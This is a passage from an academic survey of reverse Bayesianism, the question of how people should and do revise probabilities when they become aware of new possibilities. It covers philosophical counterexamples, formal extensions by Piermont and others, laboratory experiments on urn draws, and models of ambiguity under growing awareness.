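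Mahtani uses this to criticise a restricted rule that Steele and Stefánsson proposed, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two old propositions only if the discovery is "evidentially irrelevant" to them. It is irrelevant if both propositions are incompatible with everything new, or if the ratio conditional on the new propositions is the same as the old ratio. In the flat example, the landlord and Bob meet this condition because the other tenant's singing excludes both, so the rule gives the right answer. But in the coin example, Stonehenge also excludes both heads and the lion. The rule would therefore keep the probabilities of heads and the lion equal and reduce heads to 0.4, although the spectator knows that the coin is fair.

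The restriction also makes the rule trivial when a discovery refines every old state, as in the film case. "Simple" and "difficult" together cover every possibility, so conditioning on "simple or difficult" changes nothing. The restricted rule then requires only that the ratio of thriller to comedy stay the same if it stays the same.

The coin is also a problem for Karni and Vierø's own axioms. If the toss is an act and the visible faces are its consequences, then Stonehenge is a new consequence, and awareness consistency requires heads and the lion to remain equally likely. Suppose one ticket pays 10 for heads, another pays 12 for the lion, and neither pays anything for Stonehenge. Before the discovery, the spectator preferred the lion ticket, whose expected payoff was 6 against 5 for heads. With the sensible probabilities, she now prefers the heads ticket, by 5 to 3.6. The theory permits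 this reversal only if her old states were heads and tails, which would make the discovery a refinement. The axioms do not determine which description she should use.

### Separating the discovery from the learning

Defenders of the rule can attribute any change in the ratios to a separate step of learning, as Bradley does with the horse race. This also works arithmetically for the film-goer. Suppose she first gives simple and difficult language a probability of 0.5 each, and thinks that a film in simple language has a 70 per cent chance of being a thriller and one in difficult language 30 per cent. A thriller then still has probability 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. When she takes the owner into account, she raises the probability of simple language to 0.8, which raises the probability of a thriller to 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. This kind of revision, called Jeffrey conditioning, changes the probabilities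 of simple and difficult language but not the probabilities conditional on each.

Steele and Stefánsson reject this account because nothing happens between the steps, so the film-goer would have to change her mind spontaneously. They regard this as an ad hoc way to save the rule. A defender could answer that she has a reason for the revision, because she is applying old evidence about the owner to a distinction she could not make before. Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector similarly applies old test results to a new hypothesis.

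Another defence is that the propositions change. "They are warm friends" would mean one thing before the man thinks of the party and another afterwards, so there would be no ratio to compare. Mahtani warns that if every discovery replaces all the old propositions, reverse Bayesianism has no content.

Both defences can make the rule true by definition. If a change in the ratios is enough to show that a person has learned something, or that her propositions have changed, no behaviour could violate the rule. To test it, an observer needs another way to establish that she learned nothing about the old possibilities. The film-goer has a similar problem when she tries to use the rule as advice, because she cannot work out from the rule whether her discovery counts as evidence, and she needs to know this before she revises her beliefs.

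### Treating every discovery as a refinement

De Canson defends the orthodox view, arguing that the state space never needs to expand because the whole space represents what is necessarily true, and this does not change when someone has a new idea. Suppose a person wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. Her state space already contains a third possibility, "something else". When she discovers short stories, she splits "something else" into short stories and whatever remains.

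This requires a catch-all hypothesis, which many philosophers consider too obscure to have a probability. De Canson replies that a person can judge how likely a proposition is without knowing everything it covers. If the book is a present from someone who loves experimental literature, "something else" may be more likely than a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to doubt that any current theory is right. People also struggle to assign probabilities to theories they can state, so the difficulty is not unique to the catch-all.

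This view would change the starting probabilities in Mahtani's cases. The visitor could have given 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to someone else all along. The spectator could have given 0.5 to heads, 0.3 to the lion and 0.2 to some other design on the tails side. When the visitor thinks of the other tenant and the spectator thinks of Stonehenge, each would then only be naming a possibility that already had a probability, so no old probability would need to change.

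Mahtani's own explanation is similar. Suppose the singer shouts that he and Bob are both tenants. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal accommodation would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had often stayed in a cosy flat with Bob and his landlord would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, but their reactions would differ, so Mahtani infers that they already had different attitudes to the possibility, perhaps as unconscious probabilities. If so, ordinary conditioning can explain many apparent cases of awareness growth, at least when new evidence prompts them.

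The drawback of this approach is that it implies the visitor was never as unaware as she seemed, although she planned as if either Bob or the landlord must be singing. The approach also doesn't help with the film case, which was a refinement from the start.

Roussos responds to Mahtani by separating two stages. The first is awareness revision, in which the agent fits the old propositions into the new space. The second is belief extension, where reverse Bayesianism applies. Unlike the defence that adds a learning step, this response puts the extra step before reverse Bayesianism is applied.

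Awareness revision can't handle both of Mahtani's cases using only the facts about which propositions imply which, since those are the same in the flat and with the coin. The spectator must also consider why she gave heads a probability of 0.5. She did so because the coin has two equally likely sides, whatever is engraved on them, so she should keep heads and tails equal. The visitor had no similar reason for thinking that a tenant was as likely to be singing as the landlord. The rule remains testable only if people can identify such reasons before they revise their beliefs, rather than choosing which ratios to keep by seeing which revision looks sensible.

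### Extended Bayesianism

*Unforeseen Evidence*, by the economist Evan Piermont, provides a formal rule for updating beliefs when someone discovers a possibility and learns something at the same time. For example, a patient thinks he has disease A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4 or C with probability 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2. The patient cannot condition on this in the usual way, because he had no probability for C2.

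Let π₀ be his measure before the call, π₁ his measure afterwards, and S₁ the evidence, which here is "A, B or C1". The two measures satisfy extended Bayesianism if there is an interim measure π̄ such that:

- π̄(E) = π₀(E) for every event E that he could describe before the call;
- π₁(E) = π̄(E and S₁)/π̄(S₁) for every event E that he can describe afterwards.

The agent never has to hold the interim beliefs. The condition on π₁ does not apply if the evidence lies inside an old event to which he had assigned probability zero.

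| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 for C as a whole | |
| Interim | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

A is still twice as likely as B, because the news doesn't rule out any part of either. But A is now four times as likely as C, when before it was only twice as likely.

For a refinement, reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the evidence excludes nothing, so the interim beliefs are also the final beliefs. For an expansion, Piermont applies the same definition to the new measure conditional on the old state space. This version also covers discoveries that make old states null.

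The definition does not determine how the patient divides the probability of C. If he gives nearly all of it to C2, the probability of A rises almost to 2/3, and if he gives none of it to C2, A stays at 1/2. These limits are the outer and inner conditional probabilities of A, the highest and lowest that any extension of the old measure allows. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced both concepts in 1991. The limits for B are 1/3 and 1/4, and for C they are 1/4 and 0.

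*Unforeseen Evidence* describes extended Bayesianism as equivalent to keeping probabilities within these bounds, but keeping within them is not sufficient. If the patient assigns probabilities of 0.6 to A, 0.28 to B and 0.12 to C, every event is within its bounds, yet A has become more than twice as likely as B.

Piermont also characterises the rule by the patient's bets, assuming that the patient maximises expected utility and keeps the same utility function. Part of an event is "discarded" if the patient took it seriously before the news and treats it as null afterwards. Under an axiom called extension consistency, his preference between two bets can reverse only if the event that becomes less attractive contains a discarded part. Suppose one ticket pays 10 for A and another pays 25 for C. Before the news he preferred the C ticket, by 6.25 to 5, and now he prefers the A ticket, by about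 5.7 to 3.6. The axiom allows this because C contained C2. But if he preferred a ticket that pays 10 for A to one that pays 18 for B, he must still prefer it, because the news did not exclude any part of A.

Piermont proves that extension consistency holds exactly when the patient satisfies extended Bayesianism and the evidence was not impossible by his old beliefs. Extension consistency is also equivalent to a pair of conditions that an observer can check without knowing the interim beliefs. An old event with probability zero must keep probability zero, and if the evidence rules out no part of an old event, that event must not become less likely relative to any other old event. If each revision in a series of such discoveries satisfies the rule, so does the overall change from the first beliefs to the last. An observer can therefore find violations without having recorded every step.

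Extended Bayesianism therefore makes the separation of discovery and learning testable when the evidence leaves some old events intact, but it barely constrains the agent's new beliefs if every old event is partly ruled out. Suppose the film-goer thinks of language difficulty and at the same time learns for certain that tonight's film is in simple language. This excludes part of "thriller" and part of "comedy", so she may adopt any new ratio between their probabilities. Piermont accepts this result and compares such news to a paradigm shift. In Steele and Stefánsson's version of the case, she rules nothing out, so extended Bayesianism coincides with reverse Bayesianism, and her move from 0.5 to 0.62 violates both.

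### Learning that one was unaware

A person who discovers a possibility can also learn that she had been unaware of it. In one of Piermont's examples, a card player sees an opponent play moves that make no sense under the rules she knows, and concludes that he is probably irrational. Then she discovers that the game has two variants. She learns nothing definite about the rules of either, but she now thinks he is much more likely to be playing sensibly by the rules he has in mind.

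Halpern and Piermont, in *Dynamic Awareness*, model people who suspect that they are missing something. Some of the states that such a person considers possible contain "shadow propositions", which stand for things she cannot yet describe. When she becomes aware of something new, she revises her beliefs as follows:

1. She drops every state with too few shadow propositions to accommodate the discovery.
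2. She rescales the probabilities of the remaining states, as in ordinary conditioning.
3. In each remaining state, she replaces a shadow proposition with the new one. If several shadow propositions could be the new one, she may divide the state's probability between them in any way.

Suppose the card player began with these probabilities.

| | Opponent irrational | Opponent rational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
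| She is missing nothing | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| She is missing something | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 |

Discovering the variants rules out the states in which she was missing nothing. Her probability that the opponent is irrational falls from 0.84 to 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. The ratio changes because, along with the new concept, she learned that there was something she had not thought of, which she could already describe before the discovery.

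In this model, the ratio of two old events' probabilities stays the same only if that ratio was the same across the states in which the agent was missing something as across all her states. An agent who is unsure whether her awareness is complete may therefore have a reason to change her ratios whenever she discovers something. A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that such a discovery brings new knowledge and so falls outside the rule, but the rule would then apply to her only when her past unawareness is irrelevant to the question. If she is certain that her list of possibilities is complete, as in the 2013 theory, Halpern and Piermont's model does not constrain how she should revise her beliefs, because she had given the discovery probability zero.

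### Discoveries from an interested party

If the neighbour who mentions hail sells insurance for market stalls, the trader should ask why he brought it up. Halpern and Piermont consider a restaurant that can display a health rating. If diners know about the ratings, the best restaurants display theirs. The next best then do the same so that diners don't mistake them for worse ones, and so on down to the worst, which has nothing to gain. But a diner who has never heard of the ratings infers nothing when a restaurant doesn't display one.

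Suppose a restaurant's quality is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a meal there is worth that number to the diner. If she sees no rating, she will pay up to 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/4 = 7/4. If a restaurant of quality 2 displays its rating and she understands it, she will pay up to 2. If she mistakes it for the lower grade in a pass-fail system, she infers only that the quality is 1 or 2, and will pay up to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. At a price of 2, only diners who understand the rating will buy a meal, so the owner gains from displaying it only if more than seven in eight would understand it.

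Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, apply reverse Bayesianism to a similar problem. A client wants to buy work from a contractor but does not know his costs. She offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, so that contractors with different costs will choose different contracts, which economists call screening. In one example, the client is aware that a unit of work may cost the contractor 0.99 or 1.99, but not that it may cost 2.99. Before she writes the menu, he can tell her that a cost of 2.99 is possible without revealing his own cost.

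The client learns something from the contractor's decision to tell her. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply the rule only to costs she cannot exclude by considering his incentives. Suppose she at first gave 0.99 and 1.99 a probability of 1/2 each. If she thinks a contractor with either cost might have told her, the two must remain equally likely, for instance with 1/3 each and 1/3 for 2.99. If she concludes that a contractor with a cost of 0.99 would have kept quiet, she gives that cost probability zero, and the rule does not restrict the ratio between the probabilities of 1.99 and 2.99.

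When the client is unaware only of high costs, every contractor with such a cost tells her about them, because otherwise her menu would contain nothing he could profitably accept. With three possible costs, the two cheaper contractors also want her to know, partly because of reverse Bayesianism. The quantity she asks of a contractor with a cost of 1.99 depends on the ratio between the probabilities of 0.99 and 1.99, which reverse Bayesianism keeps at 1, so she asks him for no less than before. But she now includes a contract suited to a cost of 2.99, and must pay the cheaper contractors more so that they don't choose it.

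With more than three possible costs, some cheaper contractors may prefer not to tell the client what she is unaware of, because she might then concentrate on high costs and offer no contract designed for their own. When she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her, because the news would make every contractor look more expensive and those with low costs can earn more from the menu she would offer without it.

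Restricting her beliefs to costs that she cannot rule out lets her eliminate old possibilities, but not change the relative likelihood of those that remain. Suppose she initially considers costs of 0.99 and 1.99 equally likely, and thinks that a contractor with a cost of 0.99 would tell her about 2.99 half the time, while one with a cost of 1.99 always would. Under ordinary conditioning, hearing about 2.99 would make 1.99 twice as likely as 0.99. Francetich and Schipper's rule keeps them equally likely, because she cannot rule out either.

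## Experiments on whether people follow the rule

People may not follow reverse Bayesianism, even if they ought to. They often violate ordinary Bayesian updating in experiments, and keeping old probabilities in proportion takes some arithmetic.

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, found no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation contains elements of the old one. They describe their first two experiments in detail in a 2022 working paper.

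### A new prize in the urn

The first experiment involved 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. In each session, one participant drew a ball from an urn twenty times, replacing it each time, and showed every draw to the others. Each ball carried a prize of 80 or 190 tokens, and each token was worth €0.05. The others then estimated the probability of each prize and stated the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn.

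Next, the experimenters brought out a second urn, showed everyone a ball with a new prize, and emptied the second urn into the first. The new prize was 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. Participants then estimated all three probabilities and stated a new price. They never learned how many balls either urn contained.

| Prize | Original urn | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tokens | 24 of 60 (0.40) | 24 of 75 (0.32) |
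| 190 tokens | 36 of 60 (0.60) | 36 of 75 (0.48) |
| New prize | | 15 of 75 (0.20) |

Ideally, the surprise would have been unannounced and affected participants' pay, but the experimenters feared this would amount to deception, so they ran two versions. In the unannounced version, they said the urn contained "two and only two prizes", and made the draw that could settle the first selling price before bringing out the second urn. In the forewarned version, they said they might at any point add balls with different prizes, and made that draw from the enlarged urn.

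To reward honest estimates, the experimenters used a method that Karni published in 2009. The computer picks a probability at random. If a participant's estimate is at least as high, she gets a lottery that pays a prize with probability equal to the true frequency in the urn. Otherwise she gets a lottery that pays the same prize with the probability the computer picked. Suppose she believes the frequency is 0.4 but reports 0.6. If the computer picks 0.5, she gets the urn lottery, which she thinks has a 0.4 chance of paying, instead of one with a 0.5 chance. Reporting too low a number can also leave her with the lottery she thinks is worse. Since both lotteries pay the same prize, her attitude to risk doesn't affect which estimate is best for her to report.

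### The measured ratios

Depending on the treatment, participants lowered their estimates by an average of 7.5 to 10.2 percentage points for the 80-token prize and 10.8 to 13.6 points for the 190-token prize. The true frequencies fell by 8 and 12 points, respectively. The table shows what happened to the ratio of the two estimates.

| Treatment | Ratio unchanged | Ratio moved in the commoner direction | Ratio moved in the other direction | 95% interval for the average change | Bayes factor |
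|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, low prize | 23 | 29 | 23 | −0.06 to 0.05 | 14.8 |
| Unannounced, high prize | 12 | 32 | 31 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 6.6 |
| Forewarned, low prize | 23 | 37 | 33 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 9.7 |
| Forewarned, high prize | 10 | 61 | 29 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 16.4 |

Only 68 of the 343 participants in the table kept the ratio exactly the same, so the rule describes the average better than it describes most individuals. All but six of those 68 had changed their estimates. A standard test found no significant change in the ratio in three treatments, but it did find one in the forewarned treatment with a high prize (p = 0.043 after correction for multiple tests). Twice as many people moved the ratio in one direction as in the other, but Becker and colleagues suggest that most of these changes were very small.

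Finding no significant change is weak evidence for the rule, since noisy data would give the same result. Becker and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit the hypothesis of no average change than a rival hypothesis. All four favour no change. However, the rival hypothesis assumes a 50% chance that the average change is larger than one standard deviation of the individual changes. A small but systematic departure from the rule could therefore also produce a Bayes factor that favours no change.

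The intervals are more informative, because we can compare them with other ways of revising beliefs. Suppose a participant knew the true frequencies and took the new prize's 0.2 probability equally from the two old prizes. The old probabilities would fall from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.5, and their ratio from 0.67 to 0.60. A change of that size, in either direction, lies just outside three of the four intervals. The experiment therefore counts narrowly against equal subtraction, and much more strongly against taking the whole 0.2 from one prize, which would change the ratio by 0.33.

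### Whether participants were unaware

The participants' first two estimates did not have to add up to 100 per cent, so any shortfall could represent the probability of a prize they had not seen. Before the surprise, only 10 of the 344 participants left a shortfall, including 6 of the 193 whom the experimenters had forewarned. Becker and colleagues conclude that people generally did not expect an unforeseen outcome.

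Forewarned participants asked for about 137 tokens on average to sell a draw from the same original urn, while the others asked for about 110. The warning seems to have raised the value they placed on a draw, even though it barely affected the probabilities they reported. They may have taken the question about probabilities to concern the urn as it stood, or made their answers add up to 100 out of habit. Becker and colleagues interpret the higher prices as hope about the unknown, but note that people asked for a selling price tend to value uncertain prospects more highly anyway.

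Participants in the unannounced version had less reason to expect a new prize, but they could all have described a ball with a different number on it. They were more like someone who has ruled out an event than someone who lacks the concept of it. Karni and Vierø's theory covers both cases, but this experiment provides little evidence about the second. Becker and colleagues call the new prize "reasonably unforeseeable" and acknowledge that creating an objectively unforeseeable event in a laboratory is virtually impossible.

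The surprise also gave participants no reason to change the ratio. The experimenters told them that none of the added balls carried an old prize, so the numbers of 80s and 190s clearly stayed the same. Philosophers who reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule would also keep the ratio the same here. The film-goer's case, in which a new distinction makes old beliefs relevant, would be a harder test.

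This experiment also differs from the trader's discovery of hail because hail was possible before she heard of it, whereas participants could not draw the new prize until the experimenters added it to the urn. The participants therefore had to respond to a change in the urn as well as to a new possibility.

### New colours in a sample

In the second experiment, the unfamiliar outcomes were present from the start. At the University of Warwick, 174 participants each drew marbles from four virtual urns, 30 times per urn. (Becker and colleagues had planned to recruit 300, but the pandemic prevented this.) Participants knew that each urn held 100 marbles, but not which colours. One urn, for example, had 48 marbles of one colour, 28 of another and 12 each of two more. After every draw, participants estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen, and how many were of any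 other colour. They could win £6 for each urn under Karni's method.

Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to sampling, where a new colour should not change the relative likelihoods of the old ones. To test the rule, Becker and colleagues compared estimates just before and just after a third or fourth colour appeared. There was one ratio to compare when the third colour appeared and three when the fourth did.

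Two of the nine tests showed a significant change before correction for multiple testing, but none did after it. The Bayes factors favoured no change by more than 3 to 1 in seven tests, and were 1.6 and 2.3 in the other two. The ratio stayed exactly the same in 498 of the 1,169 comparisons, but in 320 of those the participant had not changed any old estimate. The screen had a button for re-entering the previous estimate, so some of these participants may have been saving effort. Leaving the old estimates unchanged satisfies the rule as long as the new colour's share comes from the marbles reserved for unseen colours.

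Of the ratios that changed, 377 became more equal and 294 became less equal, and changes toward equality were more common in all nine tests. Conference slides from 2023 add a test that pools the three ratios for the fourth colour in the first task. The 95 per cent interval for the average change is −0.64 to −0.03, which excludes zero, but the change is not significant after correction and the Bayes factor of 1.5 is inconclusive.

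This could be a small bias towards treating colours as equally common, but it could also come from how Becker and colleagues defined the ratios. They divided the estimate for the colour a participant had just ranked as more common by the estimate for the one ranked less common. If people's estimates vary randomly from draw to draw, the higher one is more likely to be too high and the lower one too low, so their ratio will tend to fall next time even if nothing new appears. Measuring how much the ratios changed after draws of familiar colours would help separate these explanations.

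### Departures from ordinary updating

The number of marbles that participants reserved for unseen colours fell by about 0.75 with each draw and by a further 8.4 with each new colour. About a third of participants still expected another colour after the thirtieth draw. Participants who started with a four-colour urn were no more prepared for surprises in later urns than those who started with a two-colour urn.

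Becker and colleagues also looked for a known bias called unpacking, in which people give the parts of an event a higher total probability than they gave the whole. Before participants saw a green marble, green belonged to "any other colour". After they drew one, their estimates for green and for the remaining unseen colours added up to more than their old estimate for "any other colour". The total would have stayed the same if the draw had taught them nothing about how common unseen colours are.

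| New colour | New total divided by old estimate, range across urns |
|---|---|
| Second | 1.23 to 1.48 |
| Third | 1.46 to 2.02 |
| Fourth | 2.23 to 2.32 |

Drawing a green marble is evidence that the urn contains more of them, so a rational participant could also raise the total. Becker and colleagues argue that this effect should weaken as people see more draws, and that the rising figures therefore point to a bias. But under De Morgan's rule, which satisfies reverse Bayesianism, the figures also rise with the number of draws. After one beetle, the rule gives a new kind a probability of 1/3. If the next beetle is of a new kind, the combined probability of that kind and any further new ones is 3/5, which is 1.8 times as high. After ten beetles of two kinds, the corresponding probabilities are 1/13 and 3/15, and the second is 2.6 times the first. Other Bayesian models imply smaller increases,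 so we cannot tell from the figures alone how much of the effect is bias.

In the first (2020) version of their paper, Becker and colleagues argued that people depart less from reverse Bayesianism than from ordinary Bayesian updating. That comparison is hard to make without knowing how an ordinary Bayesian would have responded to the same draws.

Neither experiment found that people who did better on a reasoning test followed the ratio rule more closely. This suggests that difficulty with the task was not the main reason people departed from the rule.

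### When the old proportions might change

A participant who follows the rule keeps her ratios the same, but so does one who pays little attention to them. Becker (2023) acknowledges in the registration of a third experiment, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, that the rule's prediction is "indistinguishable from a null result". The experiment therefore gave participants a reason to change their ratios.

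The 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns. The experimenters told them that the mix of colours might change after the 30th draw from the first urn, the 20th from the second and the 10th from the third. They told about half the participants that any new mix would also contain five equally common colours. Someone in this group who had estimated 48 red marbles and 28 blue ones, and then became convinced that the mix had changed, should move both estimates to 20, which would lower the ratio of red to blue from about 1.7 to 1.

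Becker and colleagues report that when the mix of colours could change, people eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. This makes it less likely that the earlier participants kept their ratios out of inertia. The switch doesn't violate reverse Bayesianism, because a change in the mix is information about the old colours. The result also doesn't show that people can do what the film-goer had to do, which is tell whether a discovery is evidence without being warned that it might be.

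### Testing choices directly

The first two experiments measured beliefs, so they provide only indirect evidence about choice invariance. Karni's method makes each estimate a kind of choice, because a participant decides which known chances she would accept in place of a bet on the urn. But to infer from her estimates how she would choose between bets with different prizes, we have to make an assumption about her preferences, such as that she maximises expected utility.

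The selling prices do not test choice invariance either. In the unannounced version, the average price fell from 110 to 86 tokens when the new prize was low and rose from 110 to 154 when it was high. These changes are consistent with the theory because a draw from the enlarged urn could yield a prize that the original urn did not contain.

An experimenter could test the rule directly by offering participants the same pair of tickets before and after the surprise. Suppose one ticket pays 32 tokens if the next ball is an 80, the other pays 20 if it is a 190, and neither pays anything for a new prize. With the true frequencies in the original urn, the first ticket has an expected value of 12.8 tokens and the second 12. If a participant then lowers both probabilities in proportion, the values fall to 10.24 and 9.6, and she should still choose the first ticket. If she instead takes 0.1 from each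 probability, the values become 9.6 and 10, and she should switch to the second. With tickets this close in value, the experimenter could detect small departures from the rule without having to infer choices from stated probabilities.

In 2017, Wenjun Ma and Burkhard Schipper used people's choices to test the assumption that risk preferences stay the same when awareness changes. Their participants chose repeatedly between sure amounts and a lottery in three phases. The first and third phases were the same for everyone. In the second, some participants faced an ordinary lottery, while others faced one with unknown chances or with outcomes they did not know about. Ma and Schipper found no significant effect on choices in the third phase, a result they called preliminary. Because the third-phase lottery had known chances, the experiment could test whether exposure to unawareness changes attitudes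 to risk, but not whether people keep choosing the same bets on uncertain events after a discovery.

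## Discoveries that bring ambiguity or shake confidence in the prior

In Karni and Vierø's theory, the trader has one probability measure before she hears of hail and one afterwards. But she has years of experience with rain and none with hail, so she may be unable to settle on a single probability for hail. A discovery can also reduce ambiguity by explaining something that had puzzled her, or it can make her doubt the beliefs she started with.

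### New states without precise probabilities

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, consider a person who maximises expected utility with a single measure before a discovery and may hold a set of measures afterwards. She then follows maxmin expected utility, judging each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Two conditions link her old and new preferences:

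- Unambiguity Consistency: the original states remain unambiguous, although new states may be ambiguous.
- Likelihood Consistency: the original states keep their relative likelihoods.

Under maxmin, a state is unambiguous if every measure in the set gives it the same probability. Unambiguity Consistency therefore fixes one number for each old state, but the numbers need not be in the old proportions. Likelihood Consistency, applied to each measure in the set, fixes the proportions but lets the measures disagree about the total probability of the old states. If both conditions hold, there is a single δ such that

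π\*(s) = (1 − δ)π(s) for every old state s and every measure π\* in the new set.

This is the 2013 rule for an expansion, except that the measures can divide δ among the new states in different ways.

Suppose the trader's neighbour tells her about small hail, which keeps customers away, and large hail, which wrecks stalls. She gives the two a total probability of 0.1, but thinks the probability of small hail could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.08.

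| | Sun | Cloud | Rain | Small hail | Large hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| After, lowest | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After, highest | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A ticket that pays 100 for small hail is worth only 2 to the agent, and so is a ticket that pays 100 for large hail, but one that pays 100 for either is worth 10. She prefers a ticket that pays 20 for rain, worth 3.6, to either of the first two. No single probability measure could explain this, because at least one kind of hail would have a probability of 0.05 or more, so its ticket would be worth at least 5. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid therefore interpret ambiguity aversion as a systematic preference for betting on old states rather than newly discovered ones.

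In Karni and Vierø's construction, a new consequence usually adds several states. If hail were a single state, its probability would have to be exactly 0.1, and discovering it could not create ambiguity.

Before the discovery, she preferred a ticket that pays 18 if it rains to one that pays 10 if it is cloudy. The table shows whether she would still prefer the rain ticket under four sets of measures she might hold after the discovery, with each ticket valued at its worst case.

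| Conditions satisfied | Probabilities of sun, cloud and rain | Cloud ticket | Rain ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 in every measure | 2.7 | 3.24 |
| Likelihood only | From 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 down to 0.3, 0.18, 0.12 | 1.8 | 2.16 |
| Unambiguity only | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 in every measure | 3 | 1.8 |
| Neither | 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 in one measure; 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 in another | 2.7 | 1.8 |

In the second row, she thinks the total probability of hail could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4. She no longer has a precise probability for rain, but cloud is still one and a half times as likely as rain under every measure, and she keeps the rain ticket. In the last row, hail's probability comes proportionally from all the old states under one measure and entirely from rain under the other. Cloud is now between one and a half and three times as likely as rain, and she switches.

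Likelihood Consistency is enough to keep the agent's old choices fixed. Let V(f) be the old expected utility of an act f, and let S be the set of old states. If f and g yield the same in every new state, then under each new measure π\* the value of f is π\*(S)V(f) plus an amount that g shares. As long as every measure gives the old states positive probability, the act with the higher V has a higher value under every measure, and therefore a higher worst-case value. Unambiguity Consistency ensures that she can still put exact probabilities on the states she knew before, but it isn't needed to keep her old choices fixed.

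Likelihood Consistency is also compatible with the supremum rule, under which an agent who had one probability measure may have several after the discovery, as long as conditioning each on the old states gives the original measure.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid also allow the person to start with a set of measures. Under full Bayesian updating, she conditions every measure in her set on what she learns. Reverse full-Bayesianism extends the 2013 rule to this case. For an expansion, conditioning every measure in the new set on the old state space must give back the old set. For a refinement, the marginals of the new measures must make up the old set. This refinement condition keeps old choices fixed and agrees with the supremum rule for equal weights.

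For an expansion, neither is guaranteed. The commuter who left her umbrella at home after hearing about pleasant snow satisfied reverse full-Bayesianism but violated the supremum rule. With equal weights before and after, that rule requires both of her new measures to give the old states the same total probability, and they gave different totals.

Dominiak and Guerdjikova (2021), in *Pessimism and optimism towards new discoveries*, describe someone who, after a refinement, has a probability estimate, a degree of confidence in it, and a degree of optimism or pessimism about what she has discovered. In a simple version of this idea, the trader estimates that half of all rain is windy but gives this estimate only 60 per cent of the weight. She divides the rest between the best and worst outcomes that an act can have in rain. A ticket that pays 100 only in windy rain is worth 0.2 × (0.6 × 50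 + 0.1 × 100) = 8 to her if she puts three-quarters of the remaining weight on the worst outcome, and 12 if she puts three-quarters of it on the best. An old act has the same outcome in windy rain as in calm rain, so neither her confidence nor her optimism affects its value.

### Ambiguity that comes from unawareness

In other cases a person is unsure because of something she has not thought of, and discovering it makes her more certain. In *Ambiguity and Awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020) describe a policymaker facing an epidemic who can run a cheap hygiene campaign or impose a quarantine. A successful campaign has a utility of 1, a successful quarantine 1/2 and an uncontrolled epidemic 0. The quarantine works with probability 4/5, so its expected utility is 0.4.

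Trials of the campaign in other countries have given results that differ by more than chance can explain, even among populations that complied equally well. The policymaker concludes that some factor other than compliance matters, but she doesn't know that this factor is household size.

| | Success if compliance is high | Success if compliance is low | Chance of high compliance | Overall success |
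|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small households | 1 | 1/2 | 3/11 | 7/11 |
| Large households | 1/2 | 0 | 9/13 | 9/26 |

Averaging the trials would give her a single number, but the weights would be guesses about which countries resemble her own, so she considers both measures and their mixtures. Under maxmin, the campaign is worth 9/26, or about 0.35, so she imposes the quarantine. Grant and colleagues interpret this as an instance of the precautionary principle.

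Then she thinks of household size, and gives small households a probability of 11/24. The two measures merge into one, in which the campaign succeeds with probability

11/24 × 7/11 + 13/24 × 9/26 = 23/48 ≈ 0.48.

She now prefers the campaign. This change violates choice invariance, because both options depend only on whether each policy works, which she could describe all along.

The general theory, the coherent multiple priors model, starts from the single measure that the policymaker would have if she were aware of every relevant proposition. Conditioning this measure on each combination of truth values of the propositions she is missing gives a measure over the states she can describe. Her set of priors consists of these measures and their mixtures. Grant and colleagues call her preference for one act over another unambiguous when the first is at least as good as the second under every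 measure in the set. Under Unanimity, the axiom behind this construction, she unambiguously prefers f to g exactly when she would prefer f to g, if fully aware, conditional on each combination of truth values of the missing propositions.

Each new proposition doubles the number of states and halves the number of conditional measures. Suppose climate also matters, the four combinations of household size and climate are equally likely, and the campaign's chances of success are as follows.

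| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Small households | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Large households | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A policymaker who has thought of neither household size nor climate has a range of 0.2 to 0.8. When she thinks of household size, she averages over it within each climate, which gives 0.6 for warm and 0.4 for cold, so her range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. When she thinks of climate too, she averages those two numbers and gets 0.5. Each average lies between the numbers it replaces, so the new range always lies inside the old one.

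If the campaign had been better than quarantine under every measure in her old set, it would therefore still be better under every measure in the new one. A discovery can reverse only choices that depended on her attitude to ambiguity. She would not have reversed her choice in the example if she had first learned how well people would comply. Given high compliance, the campaign's chance of success is at least 1/2 before the discovery and 5/8 after it, so she prefers the campaign both times. Given low compliance, its chance is 0 at worst before the discovery and 1/3 after it, so she prefers the quarantine both times.

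The model conflicts with the supremum rule, which requires every old measure to have an extension with the same weight. The measure that gives the campaign a 9/26 probability of success determined her choice, but it has no extension in the new set.

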